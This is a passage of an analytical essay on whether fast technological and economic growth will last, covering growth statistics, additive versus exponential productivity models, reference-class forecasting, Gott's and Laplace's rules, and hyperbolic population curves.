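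Broadberry and Wallis found a similar pattern in 18 countries in Europe, North America and Australasia. Average growth rose from 1.40% a year in 1820–1870 to 2.55% in 1950–2008. They attribute 79% of the increase to less shrinking and 21% to more growing. Before the nineteenth century, the economies of the four European countries with long enough records shrank in about half of all years. Across the 18 countries, economies shrank in about a third of years in the nineteenth century and about an eighth after 1950.

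This is a useful corrective to histories that cover only inventions, but the 79% is an accounting result and doesn't identify a cause. Suppose an economy alternates between growing by 3% and shrinking by 3%, and later grows by a steady 2%. Years of growth first add 1.5 percentage points to the average growth rate and later add 2, while years of shrinking first subtract 1.5 points and later subtract nothing, so three quarters of the improvement comes from less shrinking. Steady technological progress could still have produced the whole 2% trend, while something else, such as better harvests or fewer wars, smoothed out the swings.

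Broadberry and Wallis consider technology, but argue that faster progress should have raised growth in good years too, and growth in those years fell. They also note that British TFP growth rose only from 0.05% a year in 1760–1780 to 0.35% in 1831–1873, which accounts for a sixth of the rise in output growth. The argument about good years works only if the size of the swings stayed the same, as the imaginary economy shows. The TFP figures are better evidence that technology was not the only cause.

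The data also have problems. The four countries outside Europe enter the sample only in 1870, so the two periods don't cover the same group. Errors in early statistics create false booms and slumps, which exaggerate both growing and shrinking in the past. Christina Romer argued in 1986 that much of the American economy's apparent calming after the Second World War came from better record-keeping. Better records probably explain some of the decline in shrinking, but they can't explain the depth of the Great Depression or the damage of two world wars.

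Those disasters are the best modern test of the argument. Between 1910 and 1950, growth in good years increased almost everywhere in the group, but contractions deepened by about as much, so the long-run average hardly improved. Countries that already had electricity, cars and modern chemistry could still lose much of what they gained. If rare contractions are a large part of what distinguishes modern growth, the relevant record is only about 75 years long.

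### The American record since 1820

Forecasters who expect steady progress usually point to the United States. By Angus Maddison's estimates, US income per person grew about 1.7% a year between 1820 and 2008, doubling about every 41 years. The rate was 1.3% from 1820 to 1870, 1.8% from 1870 to 1913, 1.6% from 1913 to 1950, 2.5% from 1950 to 1973 and 1.8% from 1973 to 2008. There is no record of an earlier burst of growth this fast lasting as long, and these years include a civil war, two world wars and the Depression.

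The choice of country makes the record look steadier than it should. In 1820, Americans were about a quarter poorer than the British on the same estimates, so some of their early growth came from catching up. Gordon measured growth at the frontier using Britain until the early twentieth century and the United States after that, and found that it peaked in the middle of the twentieth century. People now study the American series partly because the United States became the richest large economy, which nobody could have known in 1820.

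Growth in technology has been less steady than growth in income. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) uses a series for American total factor productivity that runs to 2022. Trend growth fell from about 2.5% a year in the late 1940s to about 1% now. Income per person held up better after 1973 partly because more women took paid jobs, people spent longer in school and firms invested in more capital. The share of adults in work and the years people spend in school can't keep rising forever.

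Joel Mokyr, one of the winners of the 2025 economics prize, doubts that the slowdown in TFP reflects a slowdown in invention. In *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017), he argued that national accounts, designed for "a wheat-and-steel economy", miss a growing share of the benefits of digital goods and better services. Gordon's figures show American TFP growth falling from 1.03% a year in 1994–2004 to 0.4% in 2004–2014, yet the number of patents granted rose by more than 5% a year between 1997 and 2015. Mokyr admits that patent counts are flawed too. Measurement errors can explain a slowdown only if they have grown over time. The economist Chad Syverson objected in 2017 that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, by amounts unrelated to how heavily they used or produced digital technology. Mismeasurement probably hides some progress, but it is unlikely to account for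 the whole slowdown.

The phrase "the last 500 years" covers several records of different lengths. English productivity has probably been growing for about 400 years, though very slowly for the first 200. American incomes have grown quickly for about 200 years, and deep contractions have been rare in rich countries for about 75 years. A forecast that extends growth of 1.5% or 2% a year relies mainly on evidence from the last two centuries.

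### Does technology grow by constant amounts?

The slowdown has a simpler explanation if technology never grew exponentially. In *Additive Growth* (2023), the economist Thomas Philippon argued that TFP rises by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage, so its percentage growth rate falls over time. If American TFP in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.025 each year since. That was growth of 2.5% at first, but only 1.25% by around 1987, when TFP had doubled.

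Philippon tested the two rules by using each to forecast TFP from earlier data alone. For the United States after 1947, the typical error ten years ahead was 4.7% of the average level of TFP under the additive rule and 6.4% under the exponential rule. Twenty years ahead, the errors were 6.9% and 11.2%. To see whether luck could explain the difference, he simulated 5,000 histories in which growth really was exponential. The additive rule's error was smaller by at least 1.5 percentage points in about 2% of them, and in about 4% of those that happened to include a slowdown.

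Jones and colleagues compared the models more formally. They began in 1890 with a 10% probability that growth was additive and updated it according to how well each model had forecast TFP ten years ahead. The data before 1960 were inconclusive, but from the 1970s the probability rose and ended close to 100%. The additive model also did better in most of 23 countries, where the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger. Ireland was an exception, but its GDP is notoriously hard to interpret. TFP in Taiwan and South Korea rose in nearly straight lines even during their "miracle" decades, while the evidence for China was ambiguous.

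Productivity forecasts from an American survey of professional forecasters also matched the additive model well. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the forecasters had seen growth slow down and could have made similar predictions by extending the latest percentage rate.

The difference between the rules is tiny at first and enormous after a few centuries:

| Years from now | Adding 1% of today's level every year | Compounding at 1% a year |
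|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| 300 | 4.0 | 19.8 |

After 300 years, TFP is 4 times today's level on the additive path and about 20 times on the compound path. Annual TFP growth on the additive path has fallen to 0.25%. Income would rise more than TFP on either path, because a more productive economy can also invest in more machines and buildings. In the standard model, with capital earning a third of income, a fourfold rise in TFP eventually raises income per worker about eightfold, and a twentyfold rise increases it almost ninetyfold. Additive growth is therefore not stagnation in the ordinary sense, since each generation's income rises by more in absolute terms than the previous generation's did, even as the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

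The additive rule is hard to apply to the next 300 years mainly because the yearly gain has not stayed constant over the last 400. Philippon found that it increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The first two dates come from British income per person, because TFP estimates don't go back far enough. The 2022 version of the paper gave slightly different dates for them, the late 1600s and the early 1800s. The break in the 1930s is clearer. With American TFP in 1890 set at 1, the yearly gain rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950. Philippon links this change to the large-scale use of electricity.

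The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, pointed out that the long-run model is a series of straight lines. If each line is steeper than the last, together they can look much like an exponential curve. A single future break would also change the forecast a lot. If the yearly gain tripled after 100 years, technology would reach 8 times today's level after 300 years instead of 4. The model doesn't predict when the next break will come, or whether there will be one.

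A more technical objection is that the additive model could outperform the exponential model because it describes random errors better, even if it describes the trend worse. The additive model treats these errors as a fixed amount and the exponential model treats them as a percentage, and the yearly swings in American TFP have been about the same absolute size before and after the war. Jones and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing only how far each model's central forecast missed, and the additive model still performs better.

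They also concede that they can't rule out a curve that bends upwards more gently than an exponential. Such a bend would hardly matter over ten years, but over 300 it could matter more than anything else in the forecast. If Mokyr is right that official figures miss more and more of the benefits of new technology, the true path bends upwards more than the measured one. The additive rule describes TFP since the Second World War well and is a reasonable guide for a few decades. Over several centuries, it is best treated as a warning that "steady progress" can mean very different amounts of growth.

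### Why this burst did not fade

Mokyr first explains what held earlier societies back. Population growth cancelled out gains in income. Rulers and neighbours seized wealth, and the gains from trade that had made many places rich were easy to destroy. Above all, people seldom knew why their techniques worked. A dyer without chemistry or a miner without geology could improve a method by trial and error, but he couldn't tell which changes were worth trying. Such progress eventually runs into diminishing returns.

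Mokyr argues that science and craft began to help each other advance in the seventeenth century. Experiments by Torricelli and others showed that air has pressure and that a vacuum is possible. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 depended on both ideas. Engineers improved the engine for a century without a proper theory of heat, and watching one at work inspired Sadi Carnot to begin developing such a theory in 1824. Similarly, after the Wright brothers flew in 1903, physicists created a theory of wings to explain how flight was possible, and engineers used it to design better aircraft. Craftsmen also gave scientists instruments such as the telescope, the microscope and the barometer, which let them observe things that human senses can't detect.

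This exchange could continue because each advance raised new questions and supplied new tools for answering them. It also needed people who were free to publish and disagree, and governments that didn't let established interests block new methods. Mokyr credits the Enlightenment with spreading the belief that useful knowledge could improve human life, and with making it less acceptable for officials and monopolists to enrich themselves at public expense.

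The account is weakest on how much science the early Industrial Revolution used. Mokyr grants that textile machinery needed very little science, and that inventors such as George Stephenson and Richard Trevithick had hardly any formal training. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, writes that Mokyr also emphasises the unwritten skills of British artisans and a constant stream of small improvements. But Song China also had skilled artisans, so skill alone doesn't explain why the improvements continued.

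Several rival accounts give science a smaller part. Robert Allen argues that Britain industrialised because its wages were high and its coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour by burning fuel were profitable there but would have lost money in most other countries. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), argued that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until the eighteenth century, and that England escaped its shortage of land because it had conveniently placed coal and access to the Americas. Plantations worked by enslaved people supplied cotton and sugar that Britain would have needed enormous areas of its own land to replace.

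Others emphasize political causes. Douglass North and Barry Weingast credited the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which limited the power of the Crown and made property more secure. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that Atlantic trade had earlier enriched a merchant class, which then fought for such limits.

Knowing when English growth began helps to choose among these explanations. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680, so the revolution of 1688 can't have started it. Growth didn't jump afterwards either. In their simpler model, it was 4.2% per decade from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810. A start around 1600 fits better with printing, which had made books much cheaper and literacy more common, or with the rapid expansion of English trade. It fits less well with Mokyr's account, since England had few science-based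 techniques in 1600. His account explains why growth continued better than why it began. The same is true of coal, because land became less important to production only after 1760.

### Which causes could lapse

For a forecast, the causes that keep growth going matter more than those that started it. Britain and France lost most of their empires after 1945, and their economies then grew faster than ever before. Continued industrial growth therefore didn't depend on colonial land and forced labour, whatever they contributed to its beginning. Local coal is no longer essential either, since Switzerland and Japan became rich with little of their own. But no country has become rich without using a great deal of cheap energy.

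Societies lose knowledge less easily than they lose empires. Mokyr thinks it may even be impossible for a modern society to "unlearn" what it knows. His best evidence is that the wars and dictatorships after 1914 did not lower the world's long-run growth rate, whereas the Thirty Years' War did lasting damage to Germany. But keeping old knowledge only prevents decline. Growth requires a continuing supply of new knowledge, and discoveries could become harder to make even if science and craft keep helping each other.

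Open institutions have lapsed many times. Louis XIV drove out French Protestants, the Nazis expelled Jewish scientists, and educated young people have recently left Venezuela in large numbers. Mokyr replies that inventors can move to freer countries, and that an idea developed in one place soon becomes available everywhere. Bad government can therefore ruin a country without stopping progress worldwide. This protection depends on people and ideas being able to cross borders, and on at least a few rich, open countries to receive them. It would fail if all the leading economies closed at about the same time, or if one power controlled the others.

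Peace between the major economies could also end. Mokyr wrote in 2017 that the international order would not tolerate attacks by predatory states on small, wealthy ones. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 makes that harder to believe, even though Ukraine was poorer than Russia. Broadberry and Wallis find that changes in farming, technology, population and government budgets explain little of why economies came to shrink less, and they credit mainly political stability. If they are right, a long period of conflict could bring back the old pattern, in which losses in bad years cancel out gains in good ones, even if scientists keep making discoveries.

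## What a short, unusual period can tell us about the next one

War, closed borders or a shortage of new discoveries could end the present run of progress. To estimate how likely an ending is, a forecaster can look at how long similar periods have lasted. The answer depends more on which periods the forecaster counts as similar than on the arithmetic. To compare forecasting methods, we can use each one to estimate the chance that fast technological progress lasts another 300 years. We call a century "fast" if people can see technology improve within a lifetime.

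### The reference class problem

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Records for all 60-year-old women give one figure, records for smokers a lower one and records for runners a higher one. Each group is a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a future event. She belongs to all of them, and the group that describes her best is too small to give a reliable figure.

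Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions faces some version of this problem, though people often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. His solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The woman has one chance of reaching 80 given that she smokes and another given that she runs, and neither is her "true" chance. Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical problem unsolved, because the insurer still has to choose which figure to act on. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once but can't solve it for a single case, which is what we face in predicting the future of technology.

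The widest reference class is every century since the first stone tools. At most five of these roughly 33,000 centuries were fast, so a century picked at random has at most a 0.015% chance of being fast. If the next three centuries were independent random picks, the chance of all three being fast would be at most about three in a trillion.

Each generation inherits the tools and knowledge of the one before, so centuries are not independent samples. In 1900, the same method would have given the twentieth century about one chance in 8,000 of being fast. A small change to the reference class reverses the result. If we count only the centuries that came directly after a fast one, all four were fast, which would make continued progress look certain. Both figures come from the same history, and neither is a sensible forecast.

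### How far an outside view reaches

An outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out rather than on the details of the particular case. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called it the "external approach" and recommended it to correct overoptimistic plans. A builder who thinks through each stage of a project may find every possible delay unlikely and still finish late, because at least one delay is quite likely. The builder doesn't need to predict which delay will happen if the forecast is based on how long similar projects usually take.

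*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives an example from Kahneman's own work. In 1976 he was on a team writing a school curriculum on decision-making, whose members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months to finish. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took about eight more years to finish.

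Kahneman and Tversky also described how to combine the two kinds of information. The forecaster starts from the average of the reference class and moves only part of the way towards the intuitive estimate:

forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ measures how well such estimates have predicted outcomes in the past, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose someone expects income per person to grow at 1.5% a year for 300 years, and uses all the centuries of farming, when average growth was close to zero, as the reference class. If ρ is 0.5, the forecast falls to 0.75% a year, and incomes rise about ninefold instead of 87-fold. But if the reference class is the last two centuries, average growth is about 1.5%, so the forecast stays the same. Nobody can measure ρ for forecasts this long, because there is no set of old 300-year forecasts to check.

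Kahneman and Tversky recognised this limit, writing that forecasters always lack directly relevant data on outcomes when they look far ahead. They also noted a trade-off in choosing a class of past cases. A publisher predicting a book's sales could use all hardcover novels, a large class but perhaps too mixed. The author's earlier books are a closer match, but the new book may sell far more or fewer copies than any of them. The same trade-off applies to the history of technology. The class of all centuries is large but includes those when *Paranthropus* lived, and the only industrial civilisation we could use instead is our own, which is still going.

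In an argument about when AI would arrive, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, disagreed about how similar cases must be for an outside view. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) quotes Yudkowsky's position that they must be nearly "independent and identically distributed", like repeated rolls of one die. Hanson had suggested looking at all the events that people predicted while insisting that nothing else was comparable, and counting how many happened. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who chooses a set of cases after forming an opinion will choose one that supports it, and asked why Hanson didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied that statistical analysis is possible on any set of data, and that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

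Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He described an experiment in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was also when they said they usually finished. Past essays are a good guide to the next one because there are many of them and they are similar. There is no comparable set of past cases for the future of technology, so people play what he called "reference class tennis", in which each side proposes the comparison that gives its preferred answer. The arrival of self-improving machines could resemble the invention of farming, the origin of life or a prophesied end of the world, and each comparison leads to a different forecast. Hanson replied in the comments that people can debate which comparisons rest on well-tested ideas, and that he had never wanted to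 end the argument with a single projection.

Yudkowsky is right that experiments on homework and building projects don't show that outside views work over centuries. *The Outside View isn't magic* points out that outside views do well on such projects partly because planners are systematically optimistic, which we can see by comparing many estimates with their outcomes. No such comparison exists for forecasts of technology 300 years ahead, so we don't know whether they are usually too high or too low. But a weaker version of Hanson's point still holds, which is that a crude calculation can show which assumption a confident forecast depends on, even if nobody should adopt its result.

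It also helps to say what kind of calculation it is. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, complained that people apply the term to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, distrust of strange ideas and plain intuition. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, yet all of them benefit from the good reputation that reference classes gained in experiments. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead. A critical reviewer replied that the distinction is useful and a permanent ban too strong, but agreed that people should say more precisely what they mean. On Kokotajlo's stricter usage, the two best-known rules for predicting how long something will last are not reference-class forecasts, because neither requires other cases.

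### Gott's rule and Laplace's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that his visit came at no special time, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. Gott therefore told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), Gott applied the same reasoning to the human species and estimated, with 95% confidence, that it would last between 0.2 and 8 million years in total.

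In general, if something has lasted t years, Gott's rule says that the chance of its lasting at least T more is

t / (t + T)

If fast progress has already lasted 500 years, the rule gives a 500/800, or 62.5%, chance that it will last at least 300 more. If it has lasted 200 years, the chance is 200/500, or 40%. The rule assumes that an observer is equally likely to encounter something at any point in its lifetime.

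Laplace's rule of succession treats each century as a trial. After n successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five fast centuries, the chances for the next three are 6/7, 7/8 and 8/9, so the chance that all three are fast is 6/9, or 67%. After two fast centuries, it is 3/6, or 50%. The rule assumes that every century has the same chance of success, that the centuries are otherwise independent, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand.

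| Starting point for the past | Gott's rule | Laplace's rule, in centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years (discoveries) | 62.5% | 67% |
| 400 years (English productivity) | 57% | 62.5% |
| 200 years (income growth) | 40% | 50% |

If the relevant record is only the 75 years in which deep contractions have been rare, Gott's rule gives 20%.

Laplace's rule and Gott's rule agree closely, but one does not confirm the other. For the 500-year past, Laplace's rule gives 63% when applied to decades and 62.5% when applied to single years, the same as Gott's. For the 200-year past, the results are 41% and 40%. Laplace's rule approaches Gott's as the trials get shorter because both describe a constant but unknown risk of ending. A long past raises the forecast because it is evidence that the risk is low.

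Gott's result also depends on whether the past is measured in years or in births. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, of whom about 23 billion were born after 1650. If 100 million are born each year for the next 300 years, that adds 30 billion. The chance of 300 more years of progress is then 23/53, or 43%, measured in births, compared with 56% measured in years since 1650. Measuring in years assumes that the observer arrives at a random time, while measuring in births assumes that the observer is a random person, and Gott's rule gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

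### The case against Gott's rule

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves tested Gott's rule on cases with known answers. For a woman celebrating her 50th birthday, the rule gives a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves also considered an excited atom with a constant, known chance of decaying in any minute. An atom that has lasted 15 minutes has the same prospects as one that has just become excited, but the rule would predict a longer future for the older atom.

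The source of the error is easy to miss. In a second paper with the same main title, Caves (2008) pictured a large collection of things in progress that began at random times. Half of them are in the first half of their lives, as Gott says. That is true of the collection as a whole, or of one member whose age the observer doesn't know. Once the observer learns the age, only members of that age matter, and they may have much longer or shorter futures than Gott's rule implies. The chance of lasting T more years is then

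S(t + T) / S(t)

where S(x) is the chance, judged before anyone knew the thing's age, that it would last at least x years. This agrees with Gott's rule only if S halves every time x doubles. Caves concludes that people should use the rule only when the thing in question has no identifiable time scale, such as the human lifespan or the decay time of an atom.

Gott agrees that the rule fails for an atom with a known decay rate, but defends it for someone who starts with no idea how long the thing will last. As further support, he cites a test of the 95% version on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, and reports that it succeeded in 94.55% of cases, with one still undecided. The rule predicts that a leader will stay in power for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as they have already served. This success rate is weak evidence that the rule is useful for predicting how long a particular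 leader will last, because if 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day, about 95% of leaders had to fall within that range anyway. For a 500-year period of progress, the same rule gives a range of 13 to 19,500 more years.

Based on the age of stone tools, Gott's rule would have given slow progress in 1500 a 99.985% chance of lasting another 500 years. Slow progress didn't last that long, and although one failure doesn't refute a probabilistic rule, this one shows that the rule leaves out relevant evidence. Someone in 1500 could have known about the printing press and the new ocean routes, which the rule ignores.

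For technology, the formula with S at least points to the right evidence, which is how long fast periods last. None of the four earlier bursts of invention (Roman, Abbasid, Song and Dutch) lasted 500 years on any reasonable dates. If the modern burst is 500 years old, it has already outlasted all four, so we can't predict what happens next from their durations alone and need a model.

### A world with slow and fast periods

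The simplest model has two states. In any century, technology is either slow or fast. A slow century has a chance a of giving way to a fast one, and a fast century has a chance b of giving way to a slow one. Over a very long time, the share of centuries that are fast approaches

a / (a + b)

Fast periods can therefore be rare because they seldom start, because they end quickly, or both. The chance that a fast period lasts three more centuries is (1 − *b*)³, which doesn't depend on *a*.

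However long a slow period was, we can learn from it only that fast periods seldom start, not how long they last. Suppose fast periods start about once in 30,000 centuries in two worlds. In one, a fast period has a 50% chance of ending in each century, so the chance of three more fast centuries is 12.5%. In the other, it has a 1% chance of ending in each century, so the chance of three more is 97%. Five centuries into the first fast period, historians in both worlds would have the same record of about 30,000 slow centuries followed by five fast ones.

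A fast period survives five centuries about 3% of the time in the first world and 95% of the time in the second. After five fast centuries, historians who had thought the two worlds equally likely should therefore favour the second by about 30 to 1. This evidence comes from the length of the fast period, so it would be just as strong if the slow period had lasted only a thousand years.

The main weakness in the step from "unusual" to "may not last" is that rarity by itself is no evidence that a period will end soon. An unusual period does give only weak evidence about the future, because five centuries with no ending leave b very uncertain. But someone who says that progress will return to normal needs evidence about endings, and the earlier bursts are the best available source.

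### Counting the earlier endings

Whether the earlier bursts were the same kind of event as the modern one is open to dispute. If they were, they supply four endings. With the longer of the reasonable dates and some rounding, the Roman burst lasted two centuries, the Abbasid two, the Song three and the Dutch one. Adding five centuries for the modern burst gives 13 fast centuries with four endings, or 0.31 endings per century. If the risk is constant, the chance of no ending in the next three centuries is

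e^(−3 × 4/13) ≈ 40%

This is an illustration and not an estimate to rely on, because reasonable changes in the counting alter it:

| Assumption | Endings | Fast centuries | Chance of three more |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 13 | 40% |
| Shorter dates for the Abbasids and the Song | 4 | 11 | 34% |
| Modern burst counted from 1800 | 4 | 10 | 30% |
| Dutch burst left out | 3 | 12 | 47% |
| Four more bursts of two centuries each | 8 | 21 | 32% |

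The Dutch burst falls within the 500 years of the modern one, so the calculation counts those years twice, which is a good reason to leave the Dutch burst out. Goldstone thought such bursts were fairly common, and historians have surely missed some, so there is also good reason to add others. Long bursts are easier to notice, so the missing ones were probably short, which would make the true rate of endings higher than the calculated one.

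The calculation also treats 0.31 as if it were the known risk. If we allow for uncertainty in the same way as Gott's rule, by treating every rate of ending as equally likely beforehand, the chance becomes

(13/16)⁵ ≈ 35%

If we count five fast centuries and no endings, the same method gives 5/8, or 62.5%, which matches Gott's figure. So most of the gap between a forecast of about 60% and one of about 40% comes from whether we count the old endings.

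### Is it suspicious to live at an exceptional time?

Some people distrust any theory that puts their own era in a special position. The philosopher William MacAskill raises a form of this objection in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, which asks whether the present is the most influential time there will ever be. Only one century can be the most influential, so if human history lasts 10,000 centuries, we should give each a probability of about 1 in 10,000 before looking at any evidence. MacAskill doubts that the evidence for our own century is strong enough to overcome such a low starting probability. In 2022, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous, and he criticised both of MacAskill's arguments against the idea that we live at the most influential time, including this one.

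The argument is much weaker when applied to technological progress, because people can measure income growth and count inventions, while nobody can measure how influential the present will be. Good evidence easily overcomes a low starting probability. For example, we believe a newspaper that prints the winning lottery numbers, even though the odds against any particular set are millions to one. MacAskill himself accepts that growth today is unusually fast.

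The fact that we live in one of the first five centuries of fast technological progress doesn't favour either a short or a long forecast of how long it will last. If it ends in 300 years, living in one of only eight fast centuries in human history is a coincidence, but living this close to the start of thousands of years of fast progress would be an equally large one. Suppose human history lasts another 10,000 centuries whatever happens to technology, making 43,000 in all. A person who lands in a random century has five chances in 43,000 of landing in one of the first five fast ones, whether fast progress then stops or continues. Our position would favour one forecast only if one of them implied a much shorter history or a much smaller number of people, and even then only for someone who accepts that we should reason as if we were random members of the human race.

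A different kind of selection affects who asks the question. The Population Reference Bureau's figures imply that about a fifth of all people were born after 1650, so a period of fast progress is far less unusual when we count people instead of centuries. People in such periods are also more likely to be literate and to write about economic growth. For both reasons, it is unsurprising that an essay on whether fast progress will last was written during a period of fast progress.

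Long periods are also overrepresented among those that people observe. If half of all bursts last one century and the other half last nine, 90% of fast centuries belong to the long bursts. An observer who knows only that a burst is under way should therefore expect it to be a long one. Caves shows that this bias toward long bursts disappears once the observer knows the burst's age, because only bursts that reach that age remain possible, and each reaches it once, however long it lasts.

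People can't look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone, so our survival so far is a biased guide to the risk of extinction. Stagnation doesn't create this bias, because the people of a stagnant world would still be there to record it. The absence of worldwide stagnation since 1800 is therefore evidence that the risk of stagnation is not very high, although two centuries are a small sample.

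### Do the old endings still apply?

The modern burst's survival for 500 years is only weak evidence that the risk of a burst ending has fallen. At the rate of the four earlier bursts, which had four endings in eight centuries, a burst would have only an 8% chance of lasting that long. But the chance that at least one of five bursts would do so is about 35%, and the one that lasted is the one people are likely to write about. If the modern burst began only 200 years ago, its survival is even weaker evidence, because 37% of bursts would last 200 years at the old rate.

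There are also direct reasons to expect the current period of progress to last longer. Plague and conquest struck the places where most of the skilled people of Rome and Song China lived, whereas copies of today's knowledge exist all over the world. No army from outside the modern economy could conquer it the way the Mongols conquered the Song.

These protections do less to keep new discoveries coming. When their bursts of progress ended, the Dutch and the Chinese kept most of their techniques but stopped improving them quickly, and more copies of the techniques would not have prevented that.

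A connected world is more likely to stagnate all at once than a set of separate regions. Suppose five regions each have a 30% chance of stagnating in a given century. If their fortunes are independent, the chance that all five stagnate together is about 0.2%. If they share one economy, one set of scientific journals and the same declining supply of young researchers, the chance could be close to 30%. Greenlanders got the kayak back from their neighbours, but a world that stagnated as a whole would have no neighbours to learn from. It would also be the first case of its kind, so we can't use the ends of earlier periods of progress to estimate how often such stagnation happens or how long it lasts.

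The present world is between these extremes. Countries share their discoveries but still have separate governments, and a bad policy in one doesn't bind the rest. Someone who thinks the old endings are as likely to apply as not would average 40% and Laplace's 67%, and put the chance of 300 more years of fast progress at about 53%. That figure reflects uncertainty about whether the modern burst is a new kind of event, and better arithmetic on the same few cases won't remove that uncertainty.

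The chance that progress stays steady must be lower still, because fast progress could also speed up. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, looks at the overall pattern of world economic growth over 12,000 years and finds it hard to rule out that the steady growth of the last two centuries is a temporary departure from accelerating growth.

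## Curves fitted to the whole of economic history

Roodman reached that conclusion without choosing a reference class of past centuries that resemble our own. He looked instead for a single equation that describes all past centuries, as several researchers had done since 1960. If such an equation exists, the last 500 years are the steep part of a curve that was always bending upwards, rather than an exception to the rest of history, and a forecaster can try to extend that curve.

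### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began by questioning a standard rule of population biology. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills up. People can communicate and work together, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting its members. The three researchers, who worked in an electrical engineering department, therefore let the growth rate rise with the population. They fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and obtained

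N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Since the exponent is almost 1, population doubles roughly each time the number of years left before 2026.87 halves. The curve typically missed the estimates by only 7%. It reaches infinity on about 13 November 2026, which is a Friday and, as the physicist Victor Yakovenko notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), von Foerster's birthday.

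| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

Until the early 1990s, the world's population was higher than the curve predicted, even though its growth rate had peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then fallen. For the equation to hold, growth had to reach 3.7% in 2000 and more than 8% by 2015. No country has ever recorded a birth rate high enough for growth above 8%, even with no deaths. In early October 2026, five weeks before the equation's doomsday, there are a little over 8 billion people.

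Von Foerster and colleagues used their prediction of an infinite population to mock both sides of a debate about birth control. They wrote that technology had always kept up with population, so our descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They seriously proposed cutting the birth rate by about half. The equation failed because fertility fell steeply over the following decades. It assumed that people who live better will have more surviving children, but in the second half of the twentieth century richer people had fewer.

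Forecasters could not have predicted this failure from the quality of the fit. The researchers claimed that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. A forecaster in 1960 would have seen a relationship that had held for two thousand years, with predictions that became more precise with each new estimate, yet it was useless within forty years.

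### More people, more ideas

Kremer's 1993 paper gave the curve an economic explanation based on two assumptions, that better technology feeds more people and that more people have more ideas. Together, these imply a hyperbola. As in the notation above for English wages, income per person is A/P^α, where A is technology, P is population and α measures how much crowding lowers income. If population always grows until income is back at subsistence, each 1% improvement in technology raises population by 1/α percent. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α at 0.70 for England, so technology that is 7% better would support about 10% more people.

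Next, suppose that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that everyone can copy it. A thousand farms can use the design of a better plough as easily as one farm can, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. If c is the constant of proportionality, then

growth rate of P = (c/α) × P

This is the simplest hyperbolic case. Kremer also allowed population growth to slow at high incomes, so his full model, unlike the doomsday equation, doesn't necessarily lead to an infinite population.

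Kremer first tested whether population had grown faster when there were more people. He compared the growth rate between each pair of population estimates, going back a million years, with the population at the start of the interval. In this comparison, the growth rate is proportional to population raised to some power B, and the simplest form of the theory requires B to be 1. Roodman reports Kremer's estimates of B as 1.03 in one version and 1.22 (standard error 0.11) in another that stops in 1960.

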